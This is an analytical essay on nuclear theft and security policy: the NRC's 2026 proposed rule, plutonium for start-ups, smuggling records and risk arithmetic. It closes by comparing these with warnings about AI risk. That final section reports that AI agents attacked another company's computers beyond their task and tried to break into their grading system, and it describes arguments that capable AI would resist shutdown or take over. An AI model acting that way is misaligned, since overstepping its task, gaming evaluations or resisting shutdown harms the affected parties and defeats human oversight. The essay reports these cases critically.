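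The commissioners also approved the staff's proposal to stop rating exercises as "effective" or "ineffective". The staff argued that these labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and arguments over scenarios, and the industry agreed. They may well be right that guards learn more when a poor performance doesn't bring a formal finding against their employer. But the NRC's annual report to Congress would no longer give an overall result for each exercise, and outsiders would find it harder to follow trends like the ones Lyman describes.

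The industry is also developing a scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat (DBT) the attackers may use in one exercise. The staff acknowledged that this could create "a perception that exercises do not test the full DBT," and that perception would be accurate, at least for any single exercise. The staff argued more convincingly that a scenario combining every feature may be too artificial to teach much.

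Lyman calls the move to operator-run exercises "legally dubious". The 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations, and the agency could argue that it still does so by observing and judging an operator's exercise. The duty to limit conflicts of interest looks harder to meet.

The decision applies to power stations, which guard against sabotage. It does not yet cover the few fuel plants that would interest a thief most because they hold large amounts of bomb-usable material. Those plants guard against theft and have a separate inspection programme, but the staff have promised to pursue the same changes there "where appropriate".

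### The proposed security rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements*, published on 26 June 2026, would loosen some protections against theft and tighten others.

For plants with the most dangerous material, the rule would cut security exercises from four a year to at most three. Each shift of guards would need to take part in a full force-on-force exercise only once every three years, although the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC's reason is that training programmes are now mature, but guards leave and new ones arrive, so a mature programme can still have inexperienced people on duty.

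The rule would also replace "high assurance", the standard for physical protection, with "reasonable assurance". According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC was already using "reasonable assurance" in the 1950s to decide whether a planned reactor would be safe enough. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice and that the security rules did not demand zero risk. If they are right about the phrases, the change will have no effect on its own, but it could still have one if companies and inspectors take it as a signal to ask for less.

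The proposed rule would tighten security for a middle category of material, less useful for a weapon than the most dangerous kind but more useful than ordinary fuel. The current rules for this category date from 1979. After September 2001 the NRC ordered extra security for the categories above and below it, but not for this one, because only research and test reactors held such material at the time. Several companies are now designing reactors that need uranium enriched to just below the level that counts as highly enriched. Under the proposed rule, plants with this material would have to detect a theft promptly, be able to delay thieves who tried to take it in bulk, and analyse their site's weak points.

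UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemns most of the NRC's rule but calls the stronger protection against theft a "bright spot". Its main objections are about sabotage at power stations. Under the rule, operators could, with the NRC's approval, rely entirely on the police instead of employing armed guards. They would also no longer have to prevent every attack that severely damaged a reactor, as long as the expected radiation dose to the public stayed below a set limit.

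The NRC estimates that the whole rule, which also relaxes drug testing and other requirements, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, or roughly $45 million to $52 million a year. Its summary of costs and benefits does not include an estimate of any change in the risk of an attack. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, saving $45 million a year is worthwhile only if the rule raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than about 1 in 220. Many people would expect the increase to be smaller. But the damage could be much greater than $10 billion, and most of it would fall on people other than the companies that receive the savings.

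In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to respond. The rule was still a proposal when Lyman wrote in September.

### Plutonium for private companies

The Trump administration is also reconsidering the policy of keeping plutonium out of private hands. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 22 June that it was negotiating with five companies (Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear) over nearly 20 metric tons of surplus government plutonium. The companies would turn it into fuel for new types of reactor or use it in research. Bloomberg Government's *US to Provide Plutonium From Atomic Bombs to Fuel Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes the material as weapons-grade. In May 2025, Trump ordered the department to stop most of its work diluting surplus plutonium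 and burying it in New Mexico.

Twenty tons is about what Seaborg, in 1970, expected American plants to recover a year by the end of the decade, and about twenty times what private facilities held in the mid-1970s, when the alarm was at its height. The comparison is inexact because the twenty tons would be a single stock rather than a trade that grew every year, and the companies would work under far stricter rules than those of the 1970s.

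The department argues that the plan would turn an expensive liability into a source of energy and attract private investment. It requires each company to submit detailed plans for safety, security and safeguards, and promises continuous monitoring and "strict independent oversight".

*Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) quotes critics who doubt both the economics and the security of the plan. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear disasters, points out that getting the material is the hardest step in making a weapon. He says the United States has probably spent billions of dollars removing plutonium and highly enriched uranium from countries that did not need them. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power engineering at New York University, is not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium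 properly. No American reactor now operating was built to run on plutonium fuel. The NRC's proposed rule would delete the special security provisions for power stations that use such fuel, because no company has ever needed them, but the general rules for plutonium would still protect it.

Two features of the plan recall the problems of the 1960s. Each company must pay for its own plant, and a start-up short of money will be tempted to spend as little as its approved security plan allows. The plants would also be "DOE-authorized", so the department promoting the use of plutonium would decide whether companies are fit to handle it. Much the same conflict had led Congress to break up the AEC.

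## What has happened since, and what the absence of an attack can show

As far as the public knows, no terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb in the 52 years since Willrich and Taylor published *Nuclear Theft*. But, as they warned, people have stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and at least two groups have tried to get a bomb. Half a century without an attack rules out the highest estimates of the danger, but it is too short a period to distinguish a moderate risk from a negligible one.

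### Thefts since 1990

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, security at many of its nuclear sites deteriorated badly, and a burst of thefts followed. One of the first took place in 1992 at Luch, a research institute near Moscow. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, a longtime chemical engineer there stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over five months. The police arrested him on suspicion of stealing equipment and only then found the uranium. He had no buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. A court gave him three years' probation. He fits the first of Willrich and Taylor's five kinds of thief, an employee acting alone for money, except that he worked for a Russian state institute rather than an American company.

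Bunn counts 18 cases of theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2007 that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Three were accidental losses, in New Jersey, Japan and Germany, and the other 15 were intentional. Five of the 15 involved less than a gram, but Bunn includes them because smugglers often claim that a tiny amount is a sample of a larger stock. Russia never confirmed the Luch theft or two 1993 thefts from Russian naval sites to the IAEA, so the list leaves them out. With these and two later seizures, in Georgia and Moldova, the public record contains about 20 cases.

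The IAEA stopped publishing its list of cases after 2008, so later figures are less detailed. An IAEA fact sheet (2019) gives 12 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium from 1993 to 2018. Four years earlier, the agency gave higher totals, 13 and three, for a shorter period. It regrouped its incidents in the meantime, so small changes in these numbers don't show a trend.

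Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, of which 359 probably had some connection with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 percent of incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium, and most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine. When authorities seized material that might be usable in a weapon, they usually found grams of it, and they last seized kilograms in 1994.

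It would be a mistake to count each of the 4,626 incidents as a near miss. But the lack of a large seizure since 1994 doesn't prove that nobody has stolen a large amount since then. Nuclear Engineering International notes that governments report to the IAEA voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

The most worrying of the later cases came in 2011, when Moldovan police arrested six people who had 4.4 grams of weapon-grade uranium and claimed they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) adds that there was a real buyer, from Sudan, and that the suspected ringleader escaped. The uranium closely resembled material seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001, so smugglers may have been selling samples from the same stolen stock since the 1990s. None of the reported seizures contained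 enough for a bomb.

Willrich and Taylor had worried about a black market but doubted that it would become stable, and the record supports their doubt. The political scientist John Mueller, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, writes that none of the known thieves of highly enriched uranium had a buyer lined up, and that the authorities caught nearly all of them while they were trying to sell. He quotes the analyst Robin Frost, who found no demand except from government agents running a sting. This is fairly good evidence that the market is weak. However, a thief who already has a buyer doesn't need to look for one, so he is less likely to meet an undercover policeman and enter the record.

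### Groups that wanted a bomb

In 1977 Jenkins knew of no group that had tried to get nuclear material for a weapon, but by 2016 Bunn and colleagues could name two: Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda. A CIA team concluded that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons programme whose head reported to the group's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri. Zawahiri and Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 and 2003 al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects it believed were Russian nuclear weapons.

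Mueller finds the same programme unimpressive. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, a 2010 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he points out that the Pakistani scientists knew about processing nuclear material, not designing bombs. An al-Qaeda computer left in Afghanistan contained a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks, reportedly said that the group's work on a nuclear bomb never went beyond searching the internet. He had reason to play the work down, but American experts who examined what al-Qaeda left in Afghanistan found no sign that the group had obtained bomb material.

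The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Al-Qaeda's leaders probably wanted a bomb but were a long way from having one. This supports Willrich and Taylor's claim that some group might want a nuclear weapon. Al-Qaeda never had the nuclear material, so its case does not support their belief that a determined group with the material would be likely to succeed.

Islamic State is a better case for the sceptics. At its height it had more money, territory and recruits than al-Qaeda ever did, yet Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence of a significant nuclear programme. The most suspicious episode they report was in Belgium, where members of the group secretly filmed the home of an official at a research centre that held highly enriched uranium, for reasons investigators never established.

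These groups were also evidence against Jenkins's claim that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. Miller recounts that Bruce Hoffman challenged the claim by drawing on the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and the Tokyo attack. Hoffman argued that religious motives were replacing nationalist and ideological ones and would bring greater slaughter. By 2006 Jenkins had changed his mind, writing that many terrorists, although not all, now wanted "a lot of people watching *and* a lot of people dead".

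The change also affected Jenkins's analysis of blackmail. In a 2007 commentary for RAND, he recalled that analysts in the 1970s had imagined terrorists holding a city hostage for political concessions, but later came to fear an attack without warning. His earlier reasons for thinking that nuclear blackmail would fail offer little reassurance about a group that doesn't want to bargain.

### Four explanations for the quiet

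People have explained the absence of an attack in four ways: the danger was overstated, the safeguards worked, the plutonium economy never arrived, or the world was lucky. All four may be partly true.

Mueller is the best-known advocate of the first. He quotes Taylor, who warned in the early 1970s that the chance to stop people from making "a few bombs, here and there, now and then" had already gone, or would be gone within fifteen years. That forecast had a date, unlike "only a question of time", and as far as anyone knows it was wrong. Mueller thinks Taylor and his successors treated a long series of hard tasks as one easy one. He lists 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, including corrupting insiders, recruiting skilled and loyal staff, keeping the work secret and smuggling the bomb to its target. If a group had an even chance of overcoming each, its chance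 of overcoming them all would be:

**0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million**

With a one-in-three chance at each obstacle, the odds fall to about one in 3.5 billion. Mueller calls the even chance heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, but he has no data for it, and the result depends almost entirely on that guess. At 90 percent per obstacle, the group would succeed about 12 percent of the time. The number of obstacles is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one task into two lowers the calculated odds without making the work any harder. The obstacles aren't independent either, since a well-organised group would do better at all of them. Mueller is right that a chain of hard steps makes success unlikely, but his arithmetic can't establish that the odds are one in a million.

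The evidence that safeguards helped is better. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, reports that 52 countries had weapons-usable nuclear material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. He also credits American and Russian cooperation with securing the Soviet arsenal. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, had warned that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could still escape their control. Some 25 years later, nobody had found a loose one. Ukraine gave up the last of its weapons-usable material in 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea and armed groups seized government buildings in eastern Ukraine.

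Allison also credits the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. That campaign may have mattered as much as any guard or fence, though it isn't a safeguard in the 1970s sense.

Safeguards can't explain the whole record, though, because they were often missing. Before 1970 there were no federal rules on how American companies should guard the material, and in the early 1990s an engineer carried uranium out of Luch for months. If good security were the only thing keeping terrorists from getting a bomb, some would probably have exploited these gaps, but few if any seem to have tried.

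The third explanation is the most favourable to Willrich and Taylor, because much of their warning was about an industry that the United States never built. Bunn recalls that people expected hundreds of plutonium-fuelled reactors and tens of thousands of workers with direct access to separated plutonium. Willrich and Taylor's forecast for that world remains largely untested, although the 2026 plan to give surplus plutonium to private companies would be a small step towards it. But plutonium was never the only danger, and most of the known thefts since 1990 involved highly enriched uranium.

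Some incidents do look like lucky escapes. The police caught the Luch engineer by accident. In 2007 two teams of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African site that stored hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One team got inside, shot a worker and left without the guards confronting it. Whether or not these men wanted the uranium, the guards did not keep them from it. But an escape is lucky only if a worse outcome was reasonably likely, and a few alarming stories can't establish that. Judging the likelihood requires asking how much risk is compatible with 52 years without a terrorist nuclear attack.

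### What 52 quiet years can rule out

Suppose that the risk of a terrorist nuclear explosion somewhere in the world was the same every year from 1974 to 2026, and that each year was independent of the others. Then:

**chance of no attack in 52 years = (1 − yearly risk)⁵²**

| Yearly risk | Chance of no attack in 52 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 5.6% | 5% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 77% |
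| 0.1% | 95% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives what happened less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, the absence of an attack rules out a constant yearly risk above about 5.6 percent. It doesn't rule out a risk of 2 percent, which would mean an attack every 50 years on average. At that risk, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no attack over the whole period.

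The record also gives some evidence about yearly risks below 5.6 percent. Someone in 1974 might have thought a yearly risk of 1 in 40 and one of 1 in 2.5 million equally plausible. The higher risk gives a 27 percent chance of 52 years without an attack, and the lower one gives almost 100 percent. This person should now favour the lower figure by nearly four to one, which still leaves about a 21 percent chance that the higher figure is right. Another quiet year will hardly change that.

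In a 2004 book, Allison wrote that, without significant new preventive action, a terrorist nuclear explosion somewhere in the world was more likely than not within ten years. He bet colleagues $51 to their $49 on this forecast and lost. In 2018 he replied that a coin with a 51 percent chance of heads often lands tails, so one decade without an attack proved very little. He then put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but none occurred in that period either.

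His statistical point is correct. If both forecasts were sound, two misses in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time. But he exaggerated when he said it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" to refute a forecast of 51 percent in ten years, or about 7 percent a year. Just over four decades would be enough by the usual standard. The first forecast is harder to test because governments took preventive action, so the condition attached to it no longer held.

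This arithmetic assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful. The risk was presumably higher when Soviet security was collapsing, or when al-Qaeda had a safe base in Afghanistan, than in the 1980s. It may have fallen as countries gave up their material and risen again after 2014, when the United States and Russia stopped most of their cooperation on nuclear security. Suppose the risk was 20 percent a year from 1992 to 2001 and zero in every other year. There would still have been an 11 percent chance of no attack, so the absence of an attack does not rule out a decade of risk that high.

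The years aren't independent either. One group may pursue the same plot for several years, a first success would probably inspire imitators, and governments react to warnings. If officials tightened security because Taylor frightened them, the absence of attacks since then is partly a result of his forecast and can't be a clean test of it. A low average risk over the past half-century also doesn't guarantee a low risk next year, since the groups and the security may be different.

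### Overblown or growing

Jenkins moved closer to the sceptics as public fear grew. In 2008 he called a terrorist nuclear attack a "long-shot possibility", although he thought bin Laden wanted a bomb and would probably use one. He complained that year that two in five Americans expected terrorists to explode a nuclear bomb in an American city within five years. Jenkins distinguished nuclear terrorism, which had never happened, from "nuclear terror", the widespread fear of it. The fear itself did harm, because frightened people give up their freedoms and terrorists learn what frightens them.

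Robert Gallucci, a dean at Georgetown University, reviewed Jenkins's book of that year in "Terror In Extremis," published in *The National Interest*. He agreed that the chance of an attack on an American city in any one year was very small, but asked what it would be over ten or fifteen years if governments failed to secure the material. This is a fair question, since a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 14 percent over fifteen years. It matters much less if the yearly risk is one in 100,000, and Gallucci had no better way than Jenkins to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

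*The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) pairs opposing essays. John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, thought the threat was growing and that governments should hedge against it at once. Jenkins argued in his essay, *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years*, that the threat was overblown. He thought that keeping more states from getting nuclear weapons, and securing existing weapons and material, would also deal with most of the danger from terrorists. Both men wanted the material well guarded, so they disagreed mainly about how much separate attention terrorists deserved.

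Bunn and colleagues also thought in 2016 that the threat was rising, largely because of Islamic State. That reason soon weakened, because the group had lost its havens in Iraq and Syria by the time Allison wrote.

Leonard Weiss, of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, went further than Jenkins. In *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism* (2015) he wrote that evidence of any terrorist group working seriously to acquire a nuclear weapon was "virtually nonexistent". That is hard to reconcile with al-Qaeda's attempts to buy one, unless "seriously" means with some prospect of success. His better argument was that the debate about terrorists distracted people from the risk of nuclear war. Such a war would do far more damage than any terrorist attack, and confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis had shown that the risk was real.

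Mueller (2009), in *Atomic Obsession*, objected above all to what fear had led governments to do. He argued that attempts to keep "rogue states" from getting nuclear weapons had caused far more deaths than all nuclear explosions in history. His main example was the Iraq War, which the American government justified partly as a way to keep Iraq from passing weapons to terrorists. This is a powerful argument against starting wars on thin evidence, but it has little bearing on whether nuclear plants need more guards.

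Mueller also argued that some risks are small enough to accept even if the result would be a catastrophe. Britain could kill millions of Americans with its submarine missiles at any time, and nobody in Washington worries about it. But Americans ignore that risk because they trust the British government, and they have no reason to trust al-Qaeda. A response to Mueller published by Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Robert Gates, then defence secretary, who said that the thought of a terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction kept every senior leader awake at night. Officials see secret intelligence, so their worry is some evidence of the danger, but they also know they will be blamed if they relax and an attack follows.

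Bunn answers the sceptics that complacency is the greater danger. He thinks governments neglect security because they believe that terrorists couldn't make a bomb, that they couldn't get the material, or that it would be America's problem if they did. If he is right, the risk may be low partly because people have worried about it, and it will rise if they stop. Officials who treat half a century without an attack as proof of safety may cut the security measures that helped prevent one.

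That argument has to have a limit, or it would justify any expense. Cheney, as vice president, nearly removed that limit when he argued that the government should respond to a 1 percent chance of a terrorist bomb as if it were a certainty. It makes more sense to compare the cost of security with the damage an attack would do. The Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security in 2012, mostly to protect nuclear weapons and materials. Bunn and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a bomb somewhat smaller than the one at Hiroshima, exploded in Manhattan on a working day, could kill half a million people and do $1 trillion of direct damage. In money alone, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1 in 550. People who accept Mueller's odds will think that impossible, while those who accept Allison's will think it easy. The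 record can't settle the matter, because a yearly risk of 1 in 550 gives a 91 percent chance of 52 years without an attack.

To learn more without waiting for an attack, Bunn has proposed that American intelligence, perhaps with other countries' agencies, set up a small team to try to acquire enough nuclear material for a bomb. If the team succeeded, it would expose the smugglers and the sites that needed attention. If it failed, terrorists would probably fail too, although one failure would be weak evidence about a rare and determined group. The team would also add another government buyer to a market that, if Frost is right, has hardly any buyers except governments.

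## A historical comparison: how early warnings about AI risk were received

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position as Willrich and Taylor in 1974. They fear a disaster that has never happened, they can't put a reliable probability on it, and many of them want the industry to succeed. They worry mainly that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, but also that someone will use such systems to attack others. These warnings began in 1960, seven years before the AEC's outside panel mentioned terrorists, but binding rules took far longer to follow.

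### Warnings and replies from 1960 to 2023

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. He argued that a machine could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result its owners would hate. If it worked much faster than they did, they might notice too late to stop it. He concluded that they had to be sure in advance that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

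Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, published a "refutation" in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Wiener's argument didn't depend on machines having a will, since a badly worded instruction is enough to cause harm. But Samuel had some reason not to worry, because his program was one of the most advanced learning programs in the world and it could only play draughts.

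I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, went further in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Despite this condition, Good was hopeful, and he thought human survival depended on building the machine soon. He wrongly predicted that it would probably exist by 2000.

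In the same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper for RAND that compared AI research to alchemy. If the field was as close to its limits as he believed, nobody needed to worry about controlling its products, though he was not responding to Good. AI researchers kept missing their own forecasts over the following decades, which made his view easy to accept.

The argument reached a wide audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

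Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that some critics dismissed the concern about AI as cultish and apocalyptic, and that an American think tank called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden complained that many critics were attacking the plot of the *Terminator* films. Most serious writers on the subject worried about machines that were indifferent to people, not hostile to them.

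Eden ran a think tank on the subject, and he probably overstated how far the experts agreed. He reports that nobody at the conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010 wanted to ignore the risks of AI, but people who think those risks are imaginary seldom attend such sessions. His description of the quarrel is more reliable, and it resembles what Jenkins saw in 1977, when the debate about nuclear terrorism had become almost theological.

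Governments were more polite but did little. In October 2016 a White House report on AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

Two public statements followed in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made AI famous. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's leading scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

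Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called fears of an AI catastrophe ridiculous. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others objected that talk of a future catastrophe distracted people from the harm AI companies were already doing. Leonard Weiss had similarly complained that worry about nuclear terrorism distracted people from nuclear war.

Even some who signed the May statement saw no use in a pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

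Until about 2020, the sceptics had been more accurate about timing. That didn't refute Wiener's argument, which included no date, but it gave busy officials a good excuse to leave the matter to others.

### From "hoax" to accord in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

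In his essay of 12 September, Amodei cited this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, and that democratic countries limit the pace of progress and seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

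President Trump replied two days later. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his post that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the build-out slowed. Sam Altman of OpenAI sided with Amodei, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

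Trump hosted AI industry leaders at the White House on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary "Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu bluntly summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

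Trump's tone had softened by 19 November, when he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he opposed only globalist regulation, he might still accept American rules. In both reports, he said he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology.

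At the end of the month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow progress generally at the most advanced companies. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

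Some who share his fears thought this was too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. Using its model, the group estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

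### What scholars of AI have taken from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI and sorted them into four groups.

The first group covers the birth of nuclear technology and the early attempts to control it. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the wartime bomb project. He concluded that researchers should not leave AI safety until just before they build a powerful system, since close rivals would leave them little time. Others studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and the lesson for AI is that rivals won't accept a plan that keeps them behind.

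Works in the second group apply nuclear strategy to the rivalry between the United States and China. In one proposal, adapted from mutual assured destruction, each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects would deter both from a bid for dominance. Writers in the third group mostly ask whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many doubt that a copy would work. Works in the fourth group cover domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power stations, that require a company to show in advance that its risks are below a set limit.

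Hatz's account of these works does not mention the 1970s debate about theft, nor does any title on her reference list. Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with Russia and China is fairly close to the subject. It considers whether AI could have something like the locks on nuclear weapons. Several works treat the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator, but mainly for its work on preventing accidents. A comparison with the theft debate therefore has to start from the records of that debate and of the AI warnings.

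The gap is odd, because the 1970s resemble the present more than the 1940s do in at least two ways. The theft debate was about dangerous material held by private companies, and about an event that had never happened. The scholars in Hatz's review often point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. They also note that no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers the way Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

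| | Nuclear theft | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | A former weapon designer, a lawyer, official advisers, campaigners | Academics at first, later also the heads of AI companies |
| Regulator | The AEC and then the NRC, which licensed every holder | No federal licensing agency in the United States |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, mainly before a model exists |
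| Incidents | Unexplained shortages, hoaxes, terrorism elsewhere | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Outside audits | Congress's auditors, on site | Evaluators admitted by the company |
| Industry's response | Mostly opposed to stricter rules | Divided |
| First warning to first binding rule | 3 years 4 months | 65 years or about 2, depending on the starting point |

### Who warned, and what they stood to lose

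Taylor gave up designing weapons years before he warned the public about them. Amodei and Altman are still building the technology they warn about. They know what the newest systems can do before outsiders do, and they have a great deal of money at stake.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some think the warnings are a kind of advertising, or a way to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of both hype and "regulatory capture". Trump, by contrast, was puzzled, and asked in posts quoted by ABC News when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. A warning is more convincing when the speaker sacrifices something, so the six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, even if Lifland's group is right that it achieves very little.

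In the 1970s, the pressure for stricter nuclear security came from Congress, its auditors and the AEC's own advisers. No nuclear company said anything like what Altman said in September. In 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were asking for oversight, and the president was refusing.

However, it is easier to ask for rules in general than to accept a particular one. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after winning changes, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' response is closer to Bunn's account of the nuclear industry, which often got proposed rules weakened.

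Nuclear power companies also had much less to lose than AI companies do. Plutonium fuel promised them only a small saving, whereas AI is the main business of several very large companies, and share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's September essay. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a delay would mean many preventable deaths, and the Natural Resources Defense Council's best argument, that the country would lose little by waiting, does not apply to AI.

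### A regulator, and the wait for a rule

The AEC was slow to act, but nobody could hold special nuclear material without its permission, so it could order plants to hire armed guards once it decided they were needed. Reformers in the 1970s spent most of their effort getting an existing regulator to use powers it already had.

No American agency licenses advanced AI in this way. The federal government can still intervene, and according to ABC News it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But an occasional ban doesn't establish rules that companies can follow to avoid the next one. The accord of September 2026 sets out what they should do, but nobody can fine them for ignoring it. In this respect AI is closer to the nuclear industry before 1970, when the AEC trusted companies to protect nuclear material because it was valuable.

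The AEC's panel warned of terrorists in March 1967, and the first binding rules on guarding licensed material took effect in July 1970. A reasonable counterpart for AI is the European Union's requirement, which began in August 2025, that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. California followed in January 2026 with a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China had binding rules on AI chatbots in 2023, but they mostly covered content.

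The European rule came 65 years after Wiener's warning, 11 years after Bostrom's book and a little over two years after the 2023 statement. None of these starting points quite matches 1967. Wiener was a professor writing about machines that did not exist, while the panel was advising a regulator about material that companies already held. The 2023 statement is probably the fairest match, since the companies and their products were real by then. Counting from that statement, a binding rule followed the AI warnings somewhat faster than one followed the warnings about theft, but it did not come from the government of the country where most of the leading AI companies are.

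The first rules on a risk may not achieve much. The AEC's 1970 rules were weak, and serious ones came only in November 1973, more than six and a half years after the panel's report. The AI rules in Europe and California largely require companies to assess their own risks and write their own plans.

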